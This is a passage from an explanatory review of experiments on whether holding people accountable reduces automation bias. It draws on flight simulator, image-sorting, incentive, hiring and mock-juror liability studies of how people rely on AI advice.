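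Skitka and colleagues attributed omission errors to lapses of vigilance. Commission errors seemed to occur both because people failed to take other information into account and because they believed the aid's judgment was better than their own. These two causes roughly match the weak and strong forms of automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish. Accountable participants did more checking, so accountability probably worked mainly by reducing failures to look at the available information.

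This is good evidence that accountability can reduce automation bias. It is weaker evidence that accountability effects carry over from people to machines, because nobody in the experiment received the same advice from a person. If a human copilot had announced the events and sometimes got them wrong, accountability might have reduced errors by twice as much, or by half as much. The experiment is evidence that the effect has the same direction with machines as with people, but it can't show whether the effect is the same size.

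### Whether goals or effort explain the result

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey questioned whether accountability reduced the errors in the 2000 experiment. The participants who improved had also received a specific goal, and they may simply have put in more effort.

Skitka and colleagues could have asked another group to be as accurate as possible without mentioning that anyone would have to justify anything. If that group had improved just as much, the goal alone would have been enough to produce the improvement. This matters in practice because an agency could display a goal at the top of the officer's screen at almost no cost, whereas questioning her about her decisions takes a supervisor's time.

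The objection about effort is weaker than it may look. Tetlock thought that people who expect to justify themselves work harder at their judgments, so accountability could produce its effect through effort, and then the two explanations wouldn't compete. If accountability had made people try harder at everything, those who answered for speed or tracking should also have caught more of the aid's mistakes, but they didn't. The objection would be much stronger if a cash bonus produced the same effort and improvement without an audience. Later studies that separate incentives from justification can test this.

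The point about goals is harder to dismiss, because the four accountable groups all expected to justify themselves and differed only in what they had to justify. So, strictly speaking, the differences among them are effects of the goal.

Even so, "overall performance" is hardly a specific goal. It means doing the task well, which the control group presumably also knew they were supposed to do. Yet people who had to answer for their overall performance made fewer errors than the control group.

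Another of Skitka's experiments gives some idea of what instructions alone can do. She had 144 students fly the simulator, either alone or in pairs, with an aid that again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong recommendations. She told some students that they could check the recommendations against the gauges and the map, and others that they must. A third group also heard about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. Half of all the students also saw the word "Verify" with every recommendation.

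Neither the training nor the prompt affected omission errors. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events. In their later article, Skitka and colleagues reported that training about the errors did reduce commission errors. So a clear warning can stop some people from following bad advice, but it doesn't seem to keep them watching for events the aid fails to report.

Accountability for accuracy or overall performance reduced both kinds of error. The pattern across experiments suggests that accountability reduced omission errors more than a goal alone would have, but this comparison is risky because differences in participants and procedures may have affected the results. For commission errors, Parasuraman and Manzey could well be right that the goal explains much of the improvement.

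### Professional pilots

The people in these experiments had little at stake and had only just learned the task, whereas pilots have years of training and their mistakes can kill people. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) noted that accountability had reduced many biases, but that researchers had not yet established how far this extends to people performing a task. They described two parallel experiments, one with students and one with commercial pilots. In both, participants who saw themselves as accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

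Burdick and colleagues reported a similar pattern that year and called it an ameliorating effect of accountability. But the pattern comes from sorting people by how accountable they said they felt, not by whether the researchers had made them accountable. Mosier and colleagues made both comparisons in their 1998 report on pilots and found a significant difference only between pilots who said they felt more accountable and those who said they felt less.

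Comparing pilots by how accountable they feel can't establish a cause, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that ten of 20 pilots are careful by temperament. They check the automation eight times out of ten and, because they are careful, say they feel accountable. The other ten check it four times out of ten and say they don't. Pilots who feel accountable would then check twice as often as the rest, even if the feeling had no effect on anyone's checking. Random assignment solves this problem because it puts roughly as many careful pilots in one group as in the other.

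The influence could also run in the opposite direction, with checking producing the feeling of accountability. If pilots say after the flight how accountable they feel, one who has just caught several faults may feel ready to explain herself, while one who suspects she missed something may prefer to think nobody was going to ask.

Another concern is that researchers whose planned comparison has failed can try many others, and some will look impressive by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because students showed the same pattern as pilots. But differences in carefulness could produce that pattern in both groups, so the agreement between them doesn't remove the other problems.

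The experiment with airline pilots found no significant effect of accountability, but that doesn't show that accountability is useless to professionals. There may be no effect, or the effect may be too small for the experiment to detect. Studies with airline pilots tend to have few participants, because pilots are hard to recruit.

Pilots also already answer to their airline and to regulators, and to investigators after an accident, so expecting some questions from a psychologist adds little accountability. The control group in the 2000 experiment believed that nobody was recording its performance. That experiment may have measured the effect of going from almost no accountability to some, while the pilot experiment measured the effect of going from a lot to slightly more. This is probably only part of the explanation. Pilots who felt less accountable made more errors, so there seems to have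 been room for improvement.

The benefits officer is more like the pilots, since she already answers to a supervisor and a tribunal. If the explanation is right, telling her again that she is accountable would do little, but a new and specific demand might help, such as her supervisor asking which documents she had compared with the program's recommendation. Being a professional doesn't seem to be an obstacle in itself, since the regulators in the Utrecht study appeared to benefit from accountability.

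Experience did not protect pilots from automation bias. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire message. Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots explaining their decisions tended to "remember" cues they would have expected but that had not been there.

These false memories make it harder to improve decisions by asking people to justify them. A pilot who sincerely but wrongly remembers other signs of a fire will give a good justification for a bad decision, and her audience may well accept it. Expecting to be questioned can still make people check more carefully beforehand, but it is hard to tell from their recollections alone who checked. A supervisor who wants to know whether the officer compared the dates of birth would do better to look at a log of the documents she opened than to ask her.

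Professionals who feel accountable may also reject good advice. *Algorithm Augmented Work* reports on workers who resolved requests to fix problems, with and without an algorithmic tool. Only workers with moderate experience in the field did significantly better with the tool. The most experienced workers were best able to combine its advice with their own knowledge, but they rejected the advice. The paper's interviews and further analyses suggest that they felt more accountable for what might go wrong if they accepted it.

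This evidence is also about feelings, so it has some of the same weaknesses as the finding about pilots. Experienced workers might have rejected the tool for other reasons, such as pride, and mentioned accountability because it sounded more respectable. But the evidence points to a different risk, because these workers seem to have done without the tool's help, whereas people who felt accountable in the pilot experiment checked the automation more.

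### An aid that is often wrong

The aid in Skitka's 1999 experiment was usually right. Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, tested less reliable aids. In their experiment, 52 undergraduates performed a simulated combat identification task, in which mistakes stood for firing on one's own side or failing to identify an enemy. The aid was right 80% of the time for some students and 60% of the time for others, and some students in each group were accountable.

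Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among accountable students. Shah and Bliss suggest that making operators more accountable may improve identification and reduce the harm from an unreliable aid.

The finding suggests that accountable students depended less on the aid. Someone who always followed it would be wrong 40% of the time with the worse aid and 20% with the better one, while someone who ignored it would do equally well with either. But depending less on an aid is good only if people still use it where it helps.

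Suppose, again with invented numbers, that unaccountable students make 30 errors with the worse aid and 20 with the better one. If accountable students make 20 errors with either aid, accountability has closed the gap by helping those with the worse aid, and the others do as well as before. If they make 25 with either, the gap has also closed, but students with the better aid now do worse. An agency with a fairly good program would want to know which of these had happened before it copied the method.

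The experiment was also small. It divided 52 students among four conditions, about 13 in each, so it could easily have missed a real difference between the accountable groups. It is useful mainly because its result was in the same direction as that of the 2000 experiment, even though it used a different task and much less reliable aids.

None of these experiments shows how long the benefit lasts, and Wilkins notes that nobody knows when the effects of accountability wear off. This matters a great deal for omission errors, which people avoid only by continuing to watch for problems the aid does not flag. The flights in Skitka's 1999 experiment lasted a little over an hour altogether. An officer may use the same program for years, and the supervisor's questions will probably become routine well within that time.

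### How policy documents use this evidence

*Check the box!*, a study of AI in personnel selection, notes that many guidelines and laws, including the EU's data protection regulation, require human oversight of automated systems, so users must know that they are responsible and accountable for the decisions. Its experiment examined responsibility because, the paper argues, a person must be responsible for a task before they can be accountable for it.

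*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses what must be true of the person for such a safeguard to work. It cites the 1999 experiment as evidence of automation bias and describes it as showing that flight crews followed recommendations they would not have made themselves, but the participants were students.

Mistakenly thinking that the basic research was done on flight crews does little harm to a reader's understanding of automation bias itself, because real pilots also follow bad recommendations from automation. The mistake matters more for accountability, because imposing accountability helped people who were not pilots but made no significant difference to pilots. A reader who makes the mistake has no reason to suspect a problem. Oversight laws mostly concern people in jobs where they already answer to someone.

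The same book does sensibly recommend that oversight cover operators' agreements with the system as well as their disagreements. Otherwise, operators can easily avoid questions by agreeing with it.

In medicine, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed research on automation bias and listed emphasizing users' accountability as one way it can be reduced. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, a review for clinics that use software to help plan treatment, also recommends this, along with explaining the AI's reasoning, showing its uncertainty and training users on when the AI is reliable.

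"Emphasizing accountability" is vaguer than anything that worked in the experiments. The 2000 experiment found a benefit only when people were held accountable for accuracy or overall performance. A hospital could put up a notice saying that clinicians remain accountable for every treatment plan, but still ask them mainly about waiting times. The evidence so far gives little reason to expect the notice to make them check the software more carefully.

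Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write more cautiously in the *International AI Safety Report* that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, and these experiments don't support a much stronger claim.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) mainly recommends that users meet standards for understanding a system, designers keep its interface consistent, and organizations review their policies as the technology changes. Making operators answer for their use of the system is not among these main recommendations. The paper's examples include drivers who trusted Tesla's Autopilot, which helps with driving but requires the driver to pay attention. In the first fatal US accident with Autopilot, in 2016, the driver had been watching a movie and had ignored several alerts. Shortly before, Tesla's then president had written in an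 email that the system had made him so comfortable that he missed exits while absorbed in emails and calls.

Kahn and colleagues note that Americans often hold the driver responsible for a crash, so these drivers faced fairly serious accountability, yet some of them stopped watching the road. Drivers might pay even less attention if nobody ever blamed them, so this doesn't prove that accountability fails. But a driver whose car has behaved well for months may not expect a crash, so may never think about having to explain one. The participants in the 2000 experiment, by contrast, knew that their performance would come under scrutiny whether or not anything went wrong.

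## Which part of accountability does the work

In the 2000 flight experiment, the participants who checked the aid more had reason to think, unlike the control group, that the experimenters were recording their flights, that someone would assess their performance and that they would have to explain it. Any of these might have made them more careful. An agency that wants its officers to check a program's recommendations needs to know which one did, because some are much easier to arrange than others.

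If people check a machine more carefully only because their pay depends on it, accountability effects may seem to carry over to machines even though the financial incentive caused the extra checking.

### The parts of an accountability instruction

An instruction that makes people accountable can combine five things: being observed, being identifiable, being evaluated, having to give reasons, and facing a reward or penalty. They usually occur together, but each could occur more or less alone in the benefits office.

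A software designer might watch an anonymous recording of the officer's screen to see where people click. He observes her, but he doesn't know who she is or care whether she decides correctly. If the agency prints her name on every decision letter, she is identifiable, even if nobody who reads the letters thinks about her. An auditor might remove the names from a batch of files, score the decisions and report an average for the office. This evaluates her work without identifying her or asking her anything.

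The agency might also send officers an anonymous questionnaire about how they decided a difficult claim, to improve its manual. An officer who answers gives reasons, but nobody judges her by them. Finally, the whole office might get a day off whenever the tribunal overturns fewer than ten refusals in a month. Each officer then has something to gain from good decisions, although nobody looks at hers in particular.

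Of these five, only having to give reasons is accountability by definition. But it may have little effect on its own, because an officer who expects no one to judge her answers can write whatever comes to mind. The other four might make people take the demand for reasons seriously, or they might produce accountability effects without it.

### Being observed

The economist David Almog ran two experiments that changed little except what an observer could see. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) paid 220 people to sort blurred images into 16 categories, such as bears and bicycles. After each choice, they saw an AI recommendation and could switch to it. They earned a $5 bonus if their final answer was correct in one randomly chosen round out of 50. Everyone then joined a video call of a minute or two to hear whether they had won. Half knew from the start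 that the caller would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare this with the average.

The caller did not ask for reasons or know the participants' names, and his opinion could not affect their pay. Yet participants who expected him to review their use of the AI switched to its answer 4.5 percentage points less often, and their accuracy fell by 2.7 points.

Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, found much the same in a real job. He hired 450 freelancers to sort images with an AI's help and told them that the firm would invite 30% of them back at double the pay, using an HR specialist's ratings of their anonymous results. The workers knew that the specialist had been told to rate how accurate they would be at the same task with the same AI. Some knew that the specialist would see only their accuracy, while others knew that the specialist would also see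 how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Making switching visible to the specialist lowered it from 30.5% to 26.2% of cases, and lowered accuracy from 79.1% to 76.4%.

Workers whose switching was visible spent about 10% longer on their first answers, but these were no more accurate. They accepted fewer of the AI's recommendations but did not get better at telling good ones from bad ones. In the flight experiments, people who wanted to be careful could read a gauge, but these workers had only a blurred image and their own judgment. Being observed gave them a reason to rely on the AI less, but no better way to check it.

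The workers' worry about how using the AI would look was justified. Almog later asked returning workers to rate each other, and paid them according to their eventual partner's accuracy. Even so, they marked people down for using the AI, and three extra accepted recommendations lowered a worker's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did. Workers seem to have feared that relying on the AI would suggest a lack of confidence in their own judgment. Knowing that the specialist had heard about their strong track records did not help.

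This looks like the conformity Tetlock found between people, except that the workers were guessing what the audience liked. Neither experiment included advice from a person, so it isn't clear whether people would hide their reliance on a colleague in the same way. Almog suspects the problem is worse with AI because a system records every recommendation a worker accepts, whereas a co-worker's advice in a meeting is hard to trace. If he is right, the record is the cause, and an office that logged colleagues' advice just as thoroughly would have the same problem.

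What the benefits office logs could therefore matter a great deal. If managers receive a monthly list of how often each officer follows the program, some officers will probably reject good recommendations in order to look independent. They would have no such reason to do so if the log instead recorded which documents they opened.

### Bonuses and losses

Money can make a mistake costly even if nobody will ask about it. In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) had crowdworkers judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The workers answered, saw an AI's answer and then answered again. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Some workers expected a fixed payment. For the others, each wrong answer on half of the reviews took $0.80 from a possible bonus of $2, so three mistakes left no bonus. On the rest, each wrong answer took $0.10 from a possible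 bonus of $1.

The first version of the paper reported that high stakes led people to use the AI's advice more appropriately. Workers with $0.80 at stake were more likely than those on a fixed payment to switch to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong, but they were no better at keeping a right answer when the AI was wrong. Workers with $0.10 at stake were worse at this than those on a fixed payment, so high stakes improved resistance to bad advice only in comparison with low stakes.

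Workers who could lose money changed 16.3% of their answers after seeing the AI's advice, compared with 11.6% for the others, so they may just have relied on the AI more. This did not make them more accurate overall, because the AI was wrong half of the time. Both groups were right about 48% or 49% of the time, roughly what they would have scored by guessing.

The revised version of the paper reports mixed results from a new experiment with 302 people. When the AI gave no explanation, the threat of losing money had little effect on whether people accepted good advice, but it made them worse at resisting bad advice. When the AI highlighted the words behind its prediction, the threat helped people accept good advice. When a language model explained the prediction in sentences, the threat made people worse at both accepting good advice and resisting bad advice. People facing a loss spent 40%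 longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but this hardly changed their accuracy.

The change of baseline probably explains much of the difference between the two experiments' results. The first experiment compared people who could lose money with people who would get the same amount whatever they answered. In the new one, people in the comparison condition were paid for each correct answer, so everyone already had a reason to be accurate and the threat of a loss added less. The new experiment also recruited people from a different website and put each of them through several conditions. The original improvement was also small and came from only 85 people, so it may have been partly luck.

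Trying harder probably wouldn't have helped much either. Several people admitted that they were guessing because they could find nothing in the reviews to base an answer on.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) provides a fairer test of financial incentives, because the correct answer was usually on the screen. The researchers asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. They had written the figures themselves to control the errors. Half of the reviewers learned just before starting that the most accurate 10% would earn a £0.75 bonus on top of the basic £1.95 payment. The bonus had no meaningful effect on the reviewers' accuracy or on the number of errors they caught.

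Beck and colleagues suggest that the reviewers may already have been doing their best, or that the bonus was too small or seemed out of reach. The types of error support the idea that effort was not the main limit. Reviewers caught 82% of errors such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong cell of the table. But they caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counts as an emission, and a bonus can't do much for a reviewer who doesn't understand those rules.

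A little extra work had more effect than the bonus. Some reviewers only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to type in the correct one. Those who had to type made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. They also rejected fewer right ones, so their overall accuracy was about the same (68%, against 66% for the others). The extra work seems to have made people less willing to disagree with the AI without changing how well they judged it.

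Giving reasons takes effort, which complicates experiments on its effects. If an officer has to write a paragraph whenever she rejects a recommendation but nothing when she accepts one, she may accept more of them to save time, whatever she expects her supervisor to think.

### Incentives with feedback

Rewards had a much larger effect when people also found out whether they were right. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied cognitive surrender, their term for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Participants solved short reasoning puzzles on which the first answer that comes to mind tends to be wrong. On most puzzles they could consult an AI chat, which the researchers had set up to give some wrong answers.

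In the third of their experiments, with 450 people, some participants earned $0.20 and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. The control group got neither money nor feedback. When people in the control group consulted the AI and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 20.0% of the time. Incentives and feedback raised this to 42.3%. They also made people slightly more likely to follow the AI when it was right, in 92.2% of cases compared with 87.6%, so people had not simply become more suspicious of it.

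This is the pattern an agency would want accountability to produce, and it appeared without anyone having to justify anything. Still, people with incentives and feedback accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

People may have rejected more of the AI's wrong answers mainly because they were solving the puzzles better, not because they had become warier of the AI. Everyone attempted one puzzle without the AI, and incentives and feedback raised the share who got it right from 42.4% to 64.2%. That gain is larger than the gain on puzzles where the AI was wrong, from 30.7% to 45.5%.

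Shaw and Nave only gave people incentives and feedback together, so their experiment can't show which of them helped. The weak results for money alone in other studies suggest that feedback was important. Someone who has just learned that she followed a wrong answer from the AI has a reason to doubt its next one. The benefits officer rarely gets such immediate feedback. She may hear from the tribunal months later, and if she wrongly pays a claim, she may never find out.

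These results count somewhat against Parasuraman and Manzey's suspicion that extra effort explains the 2000 result. Money should also make people try harder, but on its own it did little in either of the studies that offered it. Extra effort could still be the explanation, because people may care more about not looking foolish in front of a researcher than about a bonus of less than a pound.

### Blame, monitoring and the right to challenge

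Spurthy Dharanikota and Akhil Ilango, of the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, plan to separate the parts of accountability in a different way. In their registered trial, *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, participants will forecast product demand from two numbers, in most cases with an AI tool's help. In the first experiment, with about 400 people, the researchers will tell some participants that they are responsible for the tool's errors and others that a separate analytics team is responsible for monitoring and correcting the tool. They will also vary what participants learn about how the tool was built and how reliable it is.

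A second experiment of the same size will separate three features: who takes the blame for errors, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether users can challenge the AI's output. Blame is a kind of penalty, and monitoring is close to being observed. The right to challenge the AI is not really part of accountability, since it gives users power over the tool rather than a duty to anyone. It could still affect their behavior, because people have little reason to check advice they can't dispute. The plan has five groups of about 80 people, but testing every combination of the three features would take eight groups. The experiment may therefore miss cases where one feature matters only alongside another, such as blame that worries people only if someone is monitoring them.

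The main measure is the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a participant forecasts that a shop will sell 400 lamps, the AI forecasts 520, and she changes her forecast to 430. She has closed 30 of the 120-lamp gap between the two forecasts, so the weight is 30 ÷ 120 = 0.25. If she had gone past the AI's forecast to 550, the weight would be 1.25, and if she had moved away from it to 380, the weight would be about −0.17. Dharanikota and Ilango may limit such values to the range from 0 to 1 or exclude extreme ones.

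The formula divides by zero when the first estimate equals the advice, so the trial treats these cases as missing. It is also unreliable when the two are close. If she starts at 400, the AI forecasts 404 and she ends at 410, the weight is 2.5, although she has barely changed her mind.

A more basic limitation is that the weight on advice measures how much people rely on the AI, not whether they should. A weight of 0.25 is too low if the shop sells 520 lamps, but too high if it sells 390. The trial therefore also measures each forecast's error as a percentage of actual demand. If the shop sells 500 lamps, a forecast of 430 is off by 14%. Almog's experiments illustrate why both measures are necessary, since a manager who saw only that workers relied less on the AI might have thought this an improvement.

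The registry lists the trial as ongoing, with no results yet. It gives January 2026 as the start of the experiment and the end of March as the date of registration, so some of the data may predate the plan. The results should show whether blame or monitoring changes how much people rely on an AI, but not what happens when people have to explain themselves, because neither experiment varies that.

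### Having to give reasons

The experiment in *Check the box!* comes closer. It was designed to study responsibility, but some participants also expected to explain their decisions. The 93 participants, mostly psychology students, played HR professionals. For each of two jobs, they chose five of ten applicants with the help of an AI dashboard that rated everyone's suitability. The researchers built three errors into each task. Two applicants had high ratings despite lacking an essential qualification, and one had a low rating because the dashboard did not recognize an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the pages with more information about each applicant.

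A control group read a plain description of the dashboard. A second group also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all relevant information. The responsibility group read instead that EU data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards. They learned this before seeing any applicants, which is when accountability tends to work best between people.

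In the first task, the control group opened an average of 8.3 of the most detailed pages on applicants' backgrounds, and the group warned about errors opened 15.2. The responsibility group opened 10.5, which was not significantly more than the control group. The results were similar in the second task, although there the warning significantly affected only how much people read of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot. Neither group chose better applicants than the control group, but everyone did well, with more than four out of five choices correct on average.

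Unlike a duty to check, a warning about errors gives people a reason to think that checking will find something. Afterwards, the responsibility group reported no more awareness of possible errors than the control group. They agreed more strongly that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible, but their recorded clicks showed no significant increase in checking.

The paper suggests that the responsibility group may have failed to improve because it was answerable for the outcome and not the process. This doesn't fit the instructions well, since the group was told it would be questioned about its reasoning. The paper's other suggestion is more convincing. People in a laboratory expect researchers to evaluate them, so the control group may have felt almost as accountable as the others. In the 2000 flight experiment, by contrast, the control group believed that nobody was recording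 its performance. If being recorded and assessed for accuracy produced most of the benefit there, a few questions about reasoning would probably add little here.

The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful effect. The responsibility group opened about two more detailed pages, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly four fewer to eight more. That range includes an effect as large as the warning's, about seven pages.

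Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret, because the responsibility group had a legal duty, a reminder that the decision was theirs and the prospect of questions, all at once. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla vary the pressure to justify by comparing decisions about a company's operations with decisions about its reporting, but these also have different audiences. Accounting researchers came closer to isolating justification when they asked some people, but not others, to justify decisions made with an aid. Still, people who write a justification usually expect someone to read and judge it, so the effect of justifying is hard to separate from the effect of being evaluated.

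Research that didn't involve machines casts some doubt on whether asking people for reasons is enough. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* reports two experiments in which people had to justify their judgments on randomly selected trials. The researchers expected this to make people rely less on their memory of similar cases and more on weighing the information by rules, which should help in some tasks and hurt in others. Having to justify their judgments made people less confident but changed neither their strategies nor their accuracy.

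No experiment with a modern AI aid has isolated the effect of having to give reasons, which is the defining part of accountability. There is better evidence on observation and money, but observation made people reject good advice, and money alone did little. The benefit in the 2000 experiment could still have come from having to give reasons or from expecting to be assessed on accuracy. None of these studies varied that expectation on its own either.

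## Justifying a decision that a machine recommended

Psychologists' findings about accountability between people may not apply unchanged when a machine only gives advice, even though the person who decides may still have to explain the decision to other people. A benefits officer who refused a claim on a program's advice has a different explanation from one who followed a colleague's advice. If the refusal turns out to be wrong, people who would not have accepted "my colleague advised it" may accept "the system advised it", or the reverse.

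How well this explanation is received depends on what the audience thinks of machines. A supervisor who thinks the program is more reliable than her staff will probably accept it, and may want a very good reason from anyone who overrides the program. A supervisor who distrusts the program may take the same explanation as an admission that the officer didn't do her job. People tend to move towards the known views of those they answer to, so accountability should make the officer defer more to a program her audience trusts and less to one it distrusts.

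Neither change necessarily improves her decisions. She may follow advice mainly because that is easier to defend (defensive reliance), or override it mainly because relying on a machine would look bad (defensive rejection).

### How much blame each mistake brings

Suppose an officer cares only about avoiding blame. The program recommends refusing a claim, and she thinks there is a chance p that the program is wrong. If she follows wrong advice, she receives an amount of blame b_f. If she overrides advice that was right, she receives b_o. A correct decision brings no blame. On average, following the program costs her p × b_f and overriding it costs her (1 − p) × b_o, so overriding is the safer choice when

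p > b_o ÷ (b_o + b_f)

This is an illustration, not a description of how real officers decide. If both mistakes bring equal blame, the threshold is 0.5, and she overrides the program whenever she thinks it is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong override brings three times as much blame, the threshold rises to 0.75. She would then follow advice to refuse a claim even if she thought the claimant had a 70% chance of being entitled to the money. If following wrong advice brings three times as much blame, the threshold falls to 0.25, and she would override advice that she thought had a 70% chance of being right.

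Doubling both kinds of blame does not change the threshold. But real officers also want to decide correctly, and the more blame they expect, the less weight that wish carries in comparison. Greater accountability should therefore push their threshold further from 0.5, in whichever direction their audience leans. The same formula applies to a colleague's advice. So accountability to a human audience has the same effect for a program as for a colleague only if the audience divides blame between following and overriding in the same proportions for both.

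The officer also has to consider which mistakes are likely to be discovered. A claimant whom she wrongly refuses may appeal, but one whom she wrongly pays has no reason to complain. Suppose both mistakes would bring equal blame if discovered, but half of wrong refusals are discovered and only a tenth of wrong payments. Her threshold for overriding a recommended refusal is then 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.17. She could therefore look defiant when the program recommends refusing and obedient when it recommends paying, without having any general attitude to machines.

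### What mock jurors hold against doctors

Much of the recent evidence on how audiences assign this blame comes from medicine. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues, in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors. They read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer, and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. Some read nothing about AI. The others learned what an AI system had concluded from the same scan, and some of them also learned how often such conclusions were wrong. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share of jurors who sided with the patient:

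| What jurors read about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| It found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| It found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors judged radiologists who had disagreed with an AI that turned out to be right more harshly than those who had worked without one. The jurors seem to have treated the AI's correct answer as evidence that a careful doctor would have seen the abnormality. But when the AI had also missed it, they were not significantly more lenient than when the radiologist had worked without AI.

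Telling jurors the AI's error rates changed this, especially in the brain bleed case. Jurors who knew that half of the AI's alarms were false blamed the radiologist much less for dismissing one. Those who knew that the AI rarely missed anything blamed the radiologist less when both had missed the bleed. Both results fit the idea that "the system advised it" is a better justification when the audience trusts the system more. Baird's team suggested instead that any reminder of the AI's imperfection makes jurors more tolerant of human mistakes. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because jurors learn from a 1% miss rate both that the AI is good and that it is fallible.

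The formula can't use 72.9 and 50 as the blame for overriding and for following, because the two figures concern different recommendations. When the AI reports a bleed, a radiologist who wrongly follows it orders an unnecessary test, and the experiment did not measure how much jurors would blame anyone for that. If, hypothetically, 10% of them would, the threshold for dismissing an alarm would be 72.9 ÷ 82.9, or 0.88. With jurors who knew that half of the alarms were false, it would still be 48.8 ÷ 58.8, or 0.83. A radiologist who cared only about blame would therefore act on every alarm even if half of them were false.

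That may be good medicine, since missing a bleed is much worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. But Baird told Penn State that radiologists have too strong an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients go through follow-up tests and the anxiety these cause as a result.

In a later experiment with 282 mock jurors, the radiologist always dismissed a correct AI alarm about a brain bleed. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, nearly 75% of jurors found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan only after seeing the alarm, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after. The patient suffered the same injury in both versions, so jurors were judging how the radiologist reached the decision as well as its outcome.

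This suggests that overriding a program would be less dangerous for the benefits officer if she recorded her own assessment before seeing the recommendation. The order may not matter, though, because the radiologist who read the scan first also read it twice, and jurors may have given credit for the extra work.

### Different audiences for the same advice

When German courts judge doctors, they rely heavily on medical experts whom they appoint themselves. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, compared 1,202 American laypeople with 248 German physicians and 1,358 German laypeople. Everyone read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose chemotherapy had harmed her. Her doctor had consulted the hospital's usual AI system, which recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one. The doctor then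 either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

The effect of the AI's advice is clearest when comparing doctors who gave the same dose. Americans rated the standard dose at 5.45 when the AI had recommended it and 5.03 when the doctor gave it against the AI's advice. For the unusual dose, the ratings were 5.16 and 4.74. With either dose, ratings were 0.42 points higher when the doctor followed the AI's advice.

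Among German physicians, the AI's support raised ratings by 0.76 points when the doctor gave the unusual dose (6.07 against 5.31), but by only 0.24 for the standard dose, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among German laypeople, the AI's support raised ratings more for the standard dose (0.30 points) than for the unusual one (0.07).

A German doctor who gives an unusual treatment on an AI's advice could therefore have a fairly good defense before a medical expert and almost none before the patient's family. The evidence is modest, since it comes from a single case and from physicians who all worked at academic hospitals, where people may be more used to such systems. But the American results, at least, match those of a study that Kevin Tobia and colleagues ran with the same scenario a few years earlier.

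None of these experiments included a doctor who followed or rejected a colleague's advice, so they show that advice from a machine changes how people assign blame, but not whether advice from a person changes it differently. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) makes that comparison for people advised on whether to behave selfishly. Participants divided responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser on a scale where 50 meant equal shares and higher numbers put more on the adviser. When the decision-maker had followed advice to be generous, ratings averaged 37.5 for a human adviser and 35.0 for an AI adviser. Participants did not punish decision-makers any less for following a human than for following an AI.

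The human adviser took slightly more of the responsibility than the machine did, but the difference is too small to matter much to the benefits officer. This is evidence that accountability effects carry over to people working with machines. However, anyone can judge whether a person behaved selfishly, while a tribunal may have little idea how far an officer could have trusted a program.

An audience's real opinions affect a decision only if the decision-maker anticipates them. Clinicians disagree about what to expect. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, an interview study, 3 of 20 clinicians worried about the legal consequences of not following an AI's recommendation, while 2 thought that AI could help them document and defend their decisions. A psychiatrist in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* expected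 no protection, and said that if a doctor trusted the machine and the patient died, "it's still the psychiatrist's fault, you know."

### When the manager has a favorite

Managers sometimes penalize people for decisions that turn out well, although such decisions bring no blame under the formula. Workplace Journal's *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations even when correct* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment by Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam. Decision-makers could follow an AI's recommendation or use their own judgment, and managers then awarded them bonuses. Those who departed from the AI's advice often received smaller bonuses, even when their own judgment had produced better results. Decision-makers responded by relying on the AI.

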